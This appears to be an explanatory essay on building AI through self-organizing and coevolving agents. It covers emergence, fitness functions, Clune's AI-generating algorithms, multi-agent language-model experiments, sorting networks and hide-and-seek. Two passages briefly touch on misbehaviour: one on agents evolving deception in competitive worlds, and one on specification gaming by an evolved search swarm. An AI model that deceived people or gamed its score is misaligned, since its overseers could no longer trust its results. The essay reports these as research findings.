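# Building AI bottom-up from coevolving, self-organizing agents, and why emergence is hard to rely on

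## What it means to leave behaviour undesigned

Bottom-up construction means building artificial intelligence without designing how its parts behave. A builder sets up collections of agents, lets the agents in each collection adapt to one another, and keeps the collections that perform the task. An agent is a program or robot that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a delivery robot, a bidding program in an online auction, or a simulated bird. A language-model agent makes its decisions using a large language model, the kind of text-trained program behind today's chatbots.

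Most engineers design a system's behaviour directly. Someone who programs a lift, for example, decides which floor it should serve next, and can predict before switching it on what it will do when two people press buttons at once.

In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, Gershenson and Heylighen (2003) propose letting a system's parts interact freely with one another and with their environment, and adapt to each other until they reach a "fit" configuration. Nobody explicitly designs, programs or controls the system's purpose, which comes out of the interactions. They add that this is only one way to build things and that "in many cases it is not appropriate". They recommend it for systems so complex that nobody can foresee all the configurations and problems, such as traffic control, groups of robots and large software systems. Payroll software would be a poor candidate because its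 correct output is known in advance.

The drawback of a system that can cope with unforeseen situations is that nobody has foreseen what it will do in them.

### Order without an organizer

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a collection that arises from the interaction of its parts and that nobody has written into any of them. The standard example is a program that the computer-graphics researcher Craig Reynolds published in 1987. Each simulated bird follows three rules: steer away from neighbours that are too close, steer towards the average heading of the neighbours, and steer towards their average position. The birds form a flock even though none of the rules specifies a flock, and when the flock meets an obstacle, it splits to go around it and rejoins on the far side. Ant trails also emerge, but the ants interact through the ground instead of through direct contact. An ant that has found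 food leaves a scent on the way home, and other ants tend to follow the scent and add to it, so a trail forms without any ant planning it.

Both are also cases of self-organization, in which parts form an ordered whole by interacting with each other, without an outside controller. In *The Science of Self-Organization and Adaptivity*, Heylighen explains this with a piece of cooling iron. The iron contains a vast number of tiny magnets that at first point in all directions. By chance, a few neighbours line up. Their fields add together and pull harder on the magnets next to them, and the alignment spreads until the whole piece has one north pole and one south pole.

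The aligned iron has reached an attractor, a state or pattern that a system settles into from many different starting points. *Self-Organization FAQ* (Lucas, 1997) gives the simplest case, a ball that comes to rest at the centre of a bowl. An attractor can also be a repeating cycle, such as a planet's orbit. Many systems have several attractors, and Heylighen notes that a chance disturbance can tip a system into any of them. Two runs of the same set-up may therefore end in different states, which matters for a commercial product.

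The word "fit" needs some care here, because in Gershenson and Heylighen's usage it does not mean useful. They define the fitness of a state by adding up the probabilities of moving into it from every state, itself included:

F(sᵢ) = Σⱼ P(sⱼ → sᵢ)

When a state's fitness F is above 1, more movement leads into the state than out of it, and the system tends to collect there. For example, suppose two delivery robots sharing a narrow corridor are always in one of three states: apart, passing each other, or jammed. From "apart" they pass with probability 0.8 and jam with probability 0.2. From "passing" they move apart with probability 0.9 and jam with probability 0.1. Once jammed, they stay jammed. The fitness of "apart" is then 0.9, that of "passing" is 0.8, and that of "jammed" is 0.2 + 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.3. Of a hundred such pairs that start apart, about four are still moving after ten meetings.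 By this measure the robots have organized themselves quite successfully, even though the result is a blockage.

Even whether a system counts as organized depends on what an observer chooses to measure. Gershenson and Heylighen imagine a swarm whose members start out scattered and motionless. As they gather, their positions become more orderly, but their velocities become less so because they were all zero at the start. The swarm's dynamics don't determine which of these measures matters, so an observer has to decide.

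### Adding an outside judge

Selection supplies that decision by choosing among competing variants according to an outside criterion, whereas in self-organization a single system settles by its own dynamics. The builder of the corridor robots might write twenty slightly different versions of their steering rules, run each for an hour, count the deliveries and keep the best five. The count comes from the builder rather than from anything in the corridor. People who evolve programs usually call such a scoring rule a fitness function, and it determines which agents the builder keeps and copies.

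The two processes work on different timescales. During the hour, each pair of robots settles into a pattern, perhaps a jam or a habit of one robot backing up to let the other pass. Between hours, the builder's rule selects among these patterns. Lucas similarly describes selection as a choice between attractors based on their emergent properties, and adds that a system may need many small mutations before it moves from one attractor's basin to another's. A builder can expect periods when altering the parts changes nothing, followed by a jump that can as easily make the behaviour worse as better.

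Self-organization and selection are less distinct than this suggests. Heylighen argues in the encyclopedia entry *Self-organization* (1997) that self-organization is itself a kind of variation and selection, in which random changes occur inside the system and the stable arrangements last, with almost no influence from the environment. For a builder, though, it matters greatly whether somebody chose the selection criterion.

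In Gershenson and Heylighen's strict version of the proposal, nobody states a purpose. A builder who scores a system by counting deliveries has stated one, and only the behaviour that produces the deliveries remains undesigned. Nearly all the practical work takes this looser form.

### One round of coevolution

In the corridor example, each version of the robots earns its score independently of the others. Coevolution is evolution in which each agent's success depends on other agents that are also changing. Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz (2020), in *New Pathways in Coevolutionary Computation*, credit the biologists Paul Ehrlich and Peter Raven with coining the word in 1964, and illustrate it with a hummingbird that pollinates the flower it feeds from and a leopard that hunts bushbuck. The hummingbird and the flower both benefit, while the leopard gains at the bushbuck's expense. Programs can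 also coevolve as partners or rivals.

Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, describe competitive coevolution as two evolutionary algorithms that run separately except during scoring. A member of one population then plays a member of the other, and the result counts towards both scores. The members of a single population can also play one another. These methods are appealing because they don't require a formula for good play, and *Coevolutionary Principles* (2012), a handbook chapter, presents them as an approach to problems for which no function for evaluating solutions is known.

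Suppose four small programs, A to D, play a game of pursuit. Each pair plays ten rounds, and a program's score against an opponent is the share of rounds it wins.

| | against A | against B | against C | against D | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.3 | – | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | – | 0.37 |

Each program's fitness is its average win rate. The builder deletes D, the least fit, then copies B, the fittest, and makes one small random change to the copy, which becomes E. That completes a generation, and the programs play again. Suppose E wins 0.3 of its rounds against A, 0.5 against B and 0.7 against C, while the results among A, B and C stay the same. The new averages are 0.67 for A, 0.50 for E, 0.47 for B and 0.37 for C.

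B has dropped from first place to third and A has risen from third to first, though neither program has changed. D was the weakest player overall but the only one that could beat A. With D gone, the population has lost whatever strategy worked against A. The average score across all four programs is 0.5 in both generations because every win is another program's loss, so these scores cannot show whether play is improving.

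The same loop runs on language-model agents. In *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026), an agent's strategy is its prompt (the written instructions the model receives) and its configuration. Each generation adds a few children, made by merging existing agents' prompts, and removes the same number of agents by a rule based on rank. Evolution changes only the instructions, not the underlying model.

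### Where the approach came from

The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby introduced the modern term "self-organizing system" in 1947, according to the review *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019). John Holland founded the theory of genetic algorithms, which solve problems by mutating and recombining partial solutions and copying the better ones. He later let the evolving units interact. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, at MIT, built robots from simple layers of behaviour with no central model of the world, and Christopher Langton launched artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in man-made systems. Reynolds's *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* traces competitive scoring in evolutionary computing to Robert Axelrod's work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. By 2014 researchers could run physical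 experiments with more than a thousand robots. Later simulations used language-model agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town of 25 such agents from 2023 and a social-media simulator that can hold a million. The company Softmax now hopes for "organic alignment", its term for agents learning to share the goal of a group they depend on.

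Language models complicate the definition of emergence. In Project Sid, which placed up to a thousand agents in the video game Minecraft, the agents became farmers, miners and guards and followed collective rules such as taxation, though nobody had scripted this. But van Duijn and colleagues point out that the models' training text is full of farmers, guards and taxes, so the agents may have retrieved the pattern instead of creating it. Simulated birds have no training text to draw on, so a claim that their behaviour is emergent is easier to check.

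### Why surprise is a poor foundation

People often call a behaviour emergent because it startled them. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère (1999), in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, turned this habit into a test with three conditions:

- **Design.** The designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its components, in one language.
- **Observation.** An observer who knows the design fully describes the behaviour of the running system in a different language, that of the whole.
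- **Surprise.** The causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to that observer.

A simulated wasp colony passes the test for emergence. Each wasp places bricks according to a lookup table of nearby brick patterns, but an observer describes the result as nest architecture, and even someone who has read the table is still surprised by it. A robot fails the test if it follows walls by combining one routine for seeking walls with another for avoiding obstacles, since anyone who knows the two routines can work out what they will do together.

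The test was meant to tighten the use of a loose term, and it does show the gap between the two descriptions. For a builder, that gap is the micro-macro problem, the difficulty of finding local rules that produce a wanted behaviour in the whole system, or of predicting the whole from the rules. But surprise is a flawed property to build on, because it can fade as the audience changes even when the rules stay the same. Ronald and colleagues concede that flocking, a clear case in 1987, may no longer pass the test because the technique has become so common in computer graphics. The definition of emergent behaviour given earlier leaves out surprise for this reason, and by that definition the wall-following robot qualifies.

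In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001), two of the test's inventors, later considered what surprise would mean in a product. They imagine an engineer who evolves a robot to clear litter from office floors at night. In tests, it picks up 72% of the items, and the customer is delighted, but the engineer can't fully explain how the robot does it. If the customer moves to another building or wants a different disposal policy, the engineer can only evolve the robot again.

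They do not conclude that engineers should give up the method. They think some surprise is unavoidable when we want machines for jobs we cannot specify, where the customer can only say "I will recognize it when I see it". Since the theory is missing, they ask for extremely rigorous testing. They also separate problems during development from problems after delivery, which seems the more useful idea. Emergence during the search for a design mostly inconveniences the engineer, while emergence in the running product affects everyone else. An evolutionary program that works out how to pack boxes on a pallet may take a very unpredictable time to finish, but anyone can inspect the packing it produces. A program that shares traffic among web servers may do well for months and then collapse under a heavy load, and inspecting its work on an ordinary day would not have revealed the problem.

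A system is reliable if it performs its function at a known failure rate, and controllable if people can change or stop what it does. Neither depends on whether its behaviour surprises anyone. A system can be reliable even if nobody can explain it, and the corridor robots fail most of the time although they are fully understood. The litter robot misses 28% of the items. If the tests were good, that is a known failure rate, at least for the floors and litter tested. The robot is only partly controllable. The engineer can switch it off, but if the staff begin to spread drawings on the floor and want them left alone, the engineer can't make the robot avoid them by editing a line of its program.

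## Choosing what to fix by hand and what to leave open

Bottom-up construction is appealing because it seems to save the engineer work. An engineer who programs a fleet of warehouse robots has to break the job into parts, such as finding a parcel, planning a route and giving way at crossings. The engineer must also understand how to do each part and foresee the conditions the robots will meet, from a spilled box to a flat battery. A builder who evolves the fleet hopes to skip all of this. The robots would divide the labour themselves, selection would keep whatever works even if nobody can explain it, and robots that keep adapting could cope with problems nobody foresaw.

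Gershenson writes in *A General Methodology for Designing Self-Organizing Systems* that it is "not necessary to understand a solution before testing it". Even so, a builder always fixes some things by hand, and much of the skill is in choosing them.

### The case for learning almost everything

The most ambitious version of the idea leaves nearly everything open. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn how to produce general AI, meaning roughly AI as smart as people or smarter. Clune says most researchers instead follow a "manual" path, in which they discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and somebody later has to put them together. His partial list of candidate blocks has dozens of items, while the successful combinations he cites used about six to thirteen. Fifty blocks would form 1,225 pairs, and the blocks in any pair might interfere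 with each other.

Clune's alternative has three "pillars". The first is to search automatically for the neural network's architecture, or how its parts connect. The second is to search for the learning method, using an outer process that adjusts a network over many tasks until it learns new ones quickly. The third is to automatically create the environments in which agents learn, which Clune considers the hardest and least studied of the three.

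POET, an algorithm Clune built with colleagues, shows one way environments might be generated. It starts with one easy obstacle course and one program that steers a simulated robot along it. When the program does well enough, POET makes a slightly altered copy of the course, perhaps with a wider gap. It keeps the new course only if it is not too easy and some current program can make progress on it. A copy of the best program then trains there, while the original keeps training on its own course. POET also moves programs between courses, and a program brought in from another course often gets much further than one that had stopped improving there.

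Coevolving rivals alone do not supply an open-ended search, one meant to keep producing new things without a fixed final goal. Programs that play against themselves or their own past versions have become very strong at the board game Go and the video game Dota. But Clune argues that no amount of such play will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry, because the world around the players stays the same. POET has a similar limit. Its builders decided that a course could contain hills, gaps and stumps, so POET will never generate a course with anything else, such as a door.

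Clune offers three main reasons to expect the approach to win. First, learned systems have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones. In computer vision, researchers spent years writing detectors for edges and textures, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own detectors performed better. Second, simple methods that can use a great deal of computing power tend to win in the long run. Third, evolution has already produced general intelligence once, which the manual path has not done.

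Designing by hand also has strong arguments in its favor, many of which Clune makes himself. It needs far less computing, and he expected it to produce more useful systems in the near and middle term. People also understand a machine better, and have more control over its values, if they built it piece by piece. Agents in a simulated world of ruthless competition might evolve to be deceptive and violent because that helps them survive. A builder who chose such a world for its faster results would gain speed but weaken alignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of what the people responsible for it intend or value.

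The history of computer vision supports a more modest conclusion than Clune draws from it, which is that learning changed what people designed by hand but did not end hand design. Researchers stopped designing edge detectors, but then put years of intense effort into designing network architectures. Clune concedes that his own approach "is not free of building blocks" and bets only that it will need fewer of them.

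### Why neither direction works alone

Any builder who leaves behaviour open has to connect local rules with the behaviour of the whole, which is known as the micro-macro problem. In *On Engineering and Emergence*, Fromm (2006) explains why neither of the obvious approaches is enough.

In top-down design, the designer starts from the requirement and works out what each part must do. This suits a machine whose parts have fixed functions. But an ant may be an explorer one moment and a carrier the next, so the requirement "find food" does not determine what any particular ant should do. The designer also cannot predict on paper what a set of rules will lead to when many agents follow them at once.

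Bottom-up design starts from the rules and runs them to see what happens, but there can be too many possible rules to try. In a one-dimensional cellular automaton, each cell in a row switches on or off according to its own state and that of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule sets the cell's next state for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Researchers have looked at all of them, and Fromm estimates that only 2 to 5% behave in a really complex way. On a flat grid, where a cell responds to itself and eight neighbours, the same count gives 2⁵¹² rules, or about 10¹⁵⁴, which is too many for anyone ever to look through.

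Fromm suggests going back and forth between the whole and its parts. The engineer states what the whole should do, guesses at rules for the parts, predicts the result, runs a simulation, compares the two, and revises the guess. The computer scientist Edgar Codd worked this way on a self-copying cellular automaton. He picked some elementary behaviours as sub-goals, wrote part of the rule, watched it run on a computer, and backtracked when it had unwanted effects. His automaton needed 8 states per cell, compared with 29 in John von Neumann's earlier design. Fromm admits that this method is the scientific method applied to an artificial world, and that it doesn't guarantee a solution.

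Evolution automates the same loop. The fitness function describes the whole, random changes alter the parts, and nobody needs a theory that connects them. Fromm sees a tradeoff between keeping a human engineer in the loop, who has to supply the ideas but understands the solution, and using an evolutionary algorithm, which does the searching but may leave the engineer unable to explain why the result works.

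The trade is possible only if a partial solution scores better than no solution. Clune borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagine breeding bacteria for intelligence by giving them IQ tests. Every bacterium scores zero, so selection can't favor one over another. A score can also mislead selection, for example by rewarding a small early gain that leads to a dead end. So the huge number of possible rules is still a problem for evolution, unless someone has chosen the rules, the environment and the score so that small improvements lead toward a solution.

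### What the builder still designs

Gershenson turns the back-and-forth into five steps:

1. Representation: decide what the elements of the system are and what each of them is trying to achieve.
2. Modelling: choose a mechanism that reduces conflict between the elements.
3. Simulation: try the mechanism, first in a simple setting and then in more realistic ones, and compare it with existing methods.
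4. Application: put it into the real system, preferably after a pilot.
5. Evaluation: measure the result and go on improving it.

Gershenson's method lets the designer return to an earlier step at any time. The first step advises dividing the system into nearly independent modules, which also divides the problem. The designer therefore still does much of the work of breaking up the task that self-organization was supposed to remove.

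In his example, traffic lights coordinate across a city without communicating or taking direction from a central computer. The coordination emerges from a rule that each light applies at its own junction. The light keeps a running total for the street that faces red, and at every time step adds the number of cars approaching on it. When the total reaches a threshold, the lights switch. If the threshold is 40, a single car waits 40 steps, while eight cars wait only five. Lone cars therefore wait until others join them, the cars begin to travel in groups, and a large group can turn a light green before reaching it. The gaps between groups leave room for crossing traffic.

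The rule worked well in light traffic but very badly in heavy traffic, where the totals rose so fast that the lights kept changing. Gershenson added a minimum time between changes. Another rule stopped a light from cutting off the tail of a passing group unless the group was very long. The final version still failed when a waiting queue stretched back to the previous junction, and he suggested that more restrictions would probably fix that. In the more realistic simulations, average speed was about 30% higher than with conventional lights, and waiting times were one-seventh as long.

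Those conventional lights ran on fixed timetables regardless of traffic. The comparison therefore shows that responding to cars helps, but not that self-organizing lights do better than lights under a central controller with the same information. Gershenson argues that a central controller would take too long to process a whole city's data, but he did not test this in these simulations.

In *Towards Evolutionary Emergence*, Bremer and Lehnhoff left more to the computer. They wanted a swarm of simple programs, called particles, to search together for the lowest point of a mathematical function, and they evolved the rule by which each particle moves. When they scored the particles on one function, evolution produced particles that went straight to the known answer. When they used several functions, it produced a swarm that followed a path through all the answers in turn. Both are cases of specification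 gaming, in which a system scores well on the stated measure without doing what its designer wanted. The particles began to search only when Bremer and Lehnhoff shifted each function by a random amount. By then they had also changed what a particle could sense, and had supplied the digits 0 to 9 because evolution was wasting effort constructing them. The swarm still behaved much like a random search, so they added three measures of swarm behaviour to the score.

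The hand-made parts of the two projects are quite similar:

| | Traffic lights (Gershenson) | Search swarm (Bremer and Lehnhoff) |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | a simulated grid of one-lane streets | four functions, randomly shifted |
| Senses and actions | count approaching cars; switch the light | read position, score and rank; move |
| Variation | the designer rewrites the rule | random changes to a small program |
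| Scoring | speed, waiting time, stopped cars | depth reached, plus three measures of swarm behaviour |
| Interaction | only through the cars | each particle sees the best one's position |
| Left open | coordination between junctions | the rule of movement |

Each entry above the last row can change the outcome. For example, a traffic light that counts vehicles gives three cars priority over a bus, while one that counts passengers gives priority to a bus carrying forty people. Self-organization can't determine which of these the city wants.

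The swarm project also shows how a builder can detect poor choices by comparing the result with random search and a good hand-designed method. Someone who only watched the particles close in on an answer might have thought the design needed no more work. On the easiest function, with 10,000 evaluations, the evolved swarm came within about 0.006 of the minimum on average, while random search came within 0.016 and a standard hand-designed swarm within 0.00005. On two other functions, random search did better than the evolved swarm. Bremer and Lehnhoff report a significant advantage over random search when the swarm had 200,000 evaluations.

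### What the shortcut costs

Anything a builder leaves open takes trials to settle. Testing twenty versions of the corridor robots for an hour each takes 20 hours per generation, so a hundred generations take 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks of running day and night. A simulator a thousand times faster than real time would take two hours.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, priced the extreme case, a rerun of the evolution of nervous systems. They counted about 10¹⁹ insects alive at a time, with a generous 10⁵ neurons each, and multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations per second. To fit a billion years into one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than life:

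10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second

The computer would have to keep this up for the whole year. Depending on how detailed the neuron model is, they put the range at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, though their printed factors give a lower end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. They concluded that even another century of steady hardware progress would not close the gap.

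An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste, since evolution was not directed at intelligence and much of selection was for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say that this might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they have no good way to tell which. Reducing the figure worked out above by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10³² operations per second, far beyond any computer. Reducing it by 25 leaves 10¹², which an ordinary graphics card exceeds, so the range is too wide to help a builder decide whether to try.

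The best-known later estimate is a total rather than a rate. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplied roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²⁵ operations per second to get 10⁴¹ operations. This "evolution anchor" was the highest of six estimates of the computation needed to train a transformative AI model with 2020 methods. The other five had central values from about 10²⁷, based on one human lifetime, to 10³⁸. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, notes that the evolution anchor carried only 10% of the weight in the final forecast. He also objects that it counts the computation done by brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment.

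How much that omission matters depends on which environment the builder chooses. Shulman and Bostrom also leave the environment out of their figures, but they think an abstract world designed to reward reasoning could take much less computation than a copy of nature. It would also be a fixed world chosen by people, so Clune's complaint about Go would apply to it.

In mid-2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The evolution anchor is 200 trillion times larger. Unannounced runs may have been larger than Grok 4's. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Lee, 2025) projected that this capacity would more than double by the end of 2026. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, forty such runs a month for six months would total roughly 5 × 10²⁷, and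 the anchor would still be 20 trillion times larger. The computing used for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace the gap would take another two decades to close.

The sums also weaken the argument that evolution has already shown the method works. Shulman and Bostrom point out that every intelligent species will find that evolution produced it, even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in an astronomically large number. Our existence proves that the process can succeed, but is much weaker evidence of how often it does. They examine the evolutionary record and conclude that it should still raise our confidence in human-level AI, but they leave open the possibility that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve.

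### How much freedom to give language-model agents

Many builders avoid this burden by starting from a trained language model. Their agents can already plan, write and talk, so the builders mainly have to choose how much of the organization to fix in advance. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested this choice on an unusually large scale, with 25,000 task runs, 8 models, groups of 4 to 256 agents and 8 ways of coordinating them. The agents organize themselves afresh for each task, such as planning a company's move to a new security system, and there is no selection between runs.

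Dochkina describes four of the eight arrangements in detail. The pilot used 8 agents and a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, on the two hardest kinds of task. A later test used 16 agents and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tasks with several dependent phases.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the roles | What an agent sees before it acts | Pilot score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | one agent, for all the others | its assignment | 0.640 | 0.767 |
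| Sequential | each agent, in a fixed order | the finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | each agent | the roles the others intend to take | 0.510 | – |
| Shared | each agent, all at once | roles from previous tasks | 0.503 | – |

The fixed order with self-chosen roles did best in both tests, beating the coordinator by 14% in the later one and full autonomy by 44% in the pilot. It also beat the coordinator with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 against 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 against 0.713). Dochkina concludes that builders should give agents a mission, a protocol and a capable model, and stop assigning roles.

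A language model scored every answer, giving 1 to 4 points each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The score is the total divided by 16, so 0.875 means 14 points and 0.767 means a little over 12. A gap of just under two points could matter in practice, but Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may favour long-winded answers. No people checked the scores, and the tasks were artificial.

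The larger difficulty is that the winning arrangement differs from the coordinator's in two ways. Its agents choose their own roles, and they also read what earlier agents have finished, while the coordinator's workers run in parallel and cannot see one another's results. Access to earlier results might therefore explain the whole gap, and letting agents choose their roles might add nothing.

The pilot scores suggest that reading finished work matters more than choosing roles freely. In the shared arrangement, agents choose their roles but see none of the current work, and they scored 0.137 below the coordinator's group. Agents that knew what the others intended to do also did poorly, at 0.510. Only the agents that could read finished work did well, at 0.875. Dochkina credits their success to the "completed outputs" each agent receives, yet her practical advice is about roles. The pilot lacks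 a test in which a coordinator assigns the roles and the workers then act in order, each reading the work before it. If that group also scored around 0.875, self-chosen roles probably contributed little, whereas a score near the coordinator's 0.767 would suggest that they explain the gain.

In a separate comparison with 8 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher when agents organized themselves freely than when their roles were fixed (0.594 against 0.574), while GLM-5 scored lower (0.519 against 0.574). Dochkina infers that models below some threshold of ability need a rigid structure. But GLM-5 was also among the models that gained from choosing their own roles in the sequential arrangement. The conditions differed, so both results can be right, and they fit the view that a weaker model can handle choosing its own role once it sees what the other agents have done.

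Some of the more striking findings are weaker evidence than they seem. Quality held steady from 64 to 256 agents, but this was measured on the easiest tasks, where scores were already around 0.96 and had little room to rise. With 256 agents, about 45% were idle. Eight agents invented 5,006 different role names over the experiments, but different names don't necessarily mean different work. The sequential arrangement is also slow. If each agent needs a minute, 16 agents take 16 minutes, while a coordinator and its parallel workers take about two.

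The best arrangement also depends on the model. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) compared seven organizations modelled on historical governments, each with its roles and workflow fixed by hand. A design based on the Tang dynasty, in which a reviewer can send plans back for revision, completed 88.2% of tasks with MiniMax M2.5, the best result for that model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash it completed 27.2%, the worst of the seven. A builder who changes the model should therefore compare arrangements again before keeping the old one.

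## Setting up agents as rivals

A builder who does not specify an agent's behaviour still has to score it, and devising the scoring formula can be as hard as programming the behaviour directly. *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours* (Channon and Damper, 1999) describes how three other researchers failed to evolve artificial fish that swim in schools. They could not find a formula that captured schooling, and decided that finding one may be at least as difficult as designing the fish's controller by hand.

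Competition removes part of this work, because the builder only has to define who wins. Craig Reynolds, who wrote the flocking program, first evolved simulated prey against a predator he had programmed himself. He later had evolving programs play tag against each other, so he no longer had to design a predator.

### How opponents become a curriculum

A game such as tag needs only one population, while a game whose sides have different jobs needs two. The builder also decides which programs play each other. With 300 programs in a population, a full round of all pairs takes 44,850 games per generation. Matching every program against the previous generation's champion takes about 300, but then the programs adapt to a single opponent. A common compromise is to match each program against a few opponents drawn at random.

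The results of the games then have to be converted into fitness scores. When one population holds solutions and the other holds tests, *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces* sets a solution's fitness in proportion to the number of tests it solves, and a test's fitness in proportion to the number of solutions that fail it.

Sorting networks are small enough to show this by hand. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparators, each of which compares the numbers at two positions and swaps them if the larger one comes first. Suppose three networks, each with two comparators, have to sort three digits, and three rows of digits serve as tests. "1–2" means a comparator on the first and second positions.

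| Network | 100 | 110 | 010 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: 1–2, then 2–3 | sorted | not sorted | sorted | 2 |
| Y: 2–3, then 1–2 | not sorted | sorted | sorted | 2 |
| Z: 1–2, then 1–3 | not sorted | sorted | not sorted | 1 |
| Networks defeated | 2 | 1 | 1 | |

The builder deletes Z, the weakest network, and replaces the test 010 with a second copy of 100, the test that defeated the most networks. X passes two of the three new tests and Y only one, so copies of X replace Y. But X sorts 100, so that test now defeats no network, while 110 defeats them all. Copies of 110 take over. A mutant of X with a third comparator, 1–2, at the end now has a large advantage, and it sorts every possible row.

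The networks' own failures, rather than a designer, determined that they would master 100 before 110, which is why people describe rivals as supplying a curriculum. The tests also became more informative. X sorts seven of the eight possible rows of three zeros and ones, so a random test would miss its one fault seven times out of eight.

### Sorting sixteen numbers

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, applied this idea to networks that sort sixteen numbers. The goal was to find a correct network with as few comparators as possible. In 1962 Bose and Nelson found a method that needed 65 comparators and conjectured that nobody could do better. Others then reduced the number to 63, to 62 and, in 1969, to 60, which was still the best known when Hillis wrote.

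Hillis first evolved the networks without rivals. He placed 65,536 of them on a grid, scored each by the share of sample inputs it sorted, let the better half breed with near neighbours, and ran this for up to 5,000 generations. The best network had 65 comparators. Progress stopped because improving a decent network usually meant making it worse first. Much of the testing was also wasted, because after a few generations almost every network passed almost every test and their scores barely differed.

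He then added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test inputs, and it scored a point for each input that the network at its spot on the grid failed to sort. Whenever a flawed design became common, tests that exposed the flaw spread too, and the design lost its advantage. Runs without parasites tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with them were still changing after tens of thousands. The best network from the runs with parasites had 61 comparators.

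The improvement from 65 to 61 is bigger than it looks, because Hillis started the population with the same 32 comparators that began most of the good networks then known. Evolution had to find only the rest, which took 33 comparators without parasites and 29 with them, compared with 28 in the best human design. He also set the minimum length at 60, so his system could match the record but not break it.

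It is less clear how much of the gain came from rivalry. Hillis also tried varying the tests over time, and from place to place on the grid, without letting them evolve. He reported results only for the evolving tests, because those were the most interesting. Perhaps any changing set of tests would have got the networks some of the way from 65 to 61.

Sorting networks are also unusually safe to evolve this way because the finished network can be checked completely. A network that sorts every row of zeros and ones will sort any numbers. For sixteen positions there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such rows, so a computer can test them all and verify the network however it evolved. Running that full check on the whole population would take 4.3 billion trials per generation, while testing with parasites took at most 1.3 million. A builder can therefore use a few hostile tests during the search and the full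 check at the end.

Most agents can't be checked this way. Nobody can list every situation a warehouse robot might meet, for example. Often the only evidence that an agent is good is that it beats its current opponents, which may be weak or may have lost skills their ancestors had.

### Hide-and-seek

Competition can also produce behaviour the builder had not thought of. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, whose bodies and controllers changed together. The creatures competed in pairs for a cube placed between them, and each scored by ending up closer to it than its opponent. Some evolved arms to pull the cube in, while others covered it or shoved the opponent away.

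The best-known later experiment kept the agents' bodies fixed and used far more computing power. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. Instead of breeding, the agents improved by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself to collect more reward. This still counts as coevolution because both teams kept learning.

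One to three hiders and one to three seekers played among randomly placed walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could move, grab an object, or lock it in place. The seekers could not move for the first 96 of a game's 240 time steps, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, according to OpenAI, each hider received +1 at every step when the whole team was out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. Each seeker received the opposite. Agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp. If the hiders stayed hidden for 100 of the remaining 144 steps, each hider would finish with 100 − 44 = 56 points and each seeker with −56.

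The researchers identified six stages of play:

| Games played, in total | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| from the start | both | seekers chase, hiders run |
| about 25 million | hiders | build a shelter from boxes and walls |
| about 100 million | seekers | push a ramp to the shelter and climb in |
| about 110 million | hiders | take the ramps away and lock them before the seekers can move |
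| about 380 million | seekers | climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter |
| later | hiders | lock every box before building |

Each strategy gave the other team a reason to learn something that had been useless before. A ramp is little help to a seeker while the hiders are in the open, but once they are behind a wall, the seeker can use it to climb over. For comparison, the researchers trained agents with no opponents and rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar states. These agents pushed objects around with no apparent purpose and built nothing like a shelter.

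Nobody wrote the curriculum, but producing it took a lot of computation. In the main configuration, the agents needed about 132 million games, or 31.7 billion time steps, to reach the stage at which hiders lock the ramps. This took 34 hours on a large computing system. When the team cut the amount of play used for each update to a quarter or an eighth, the agents never reached that stage within the number of games allowed. Fewer of the strategies appeared when the rooms and objects varied less.

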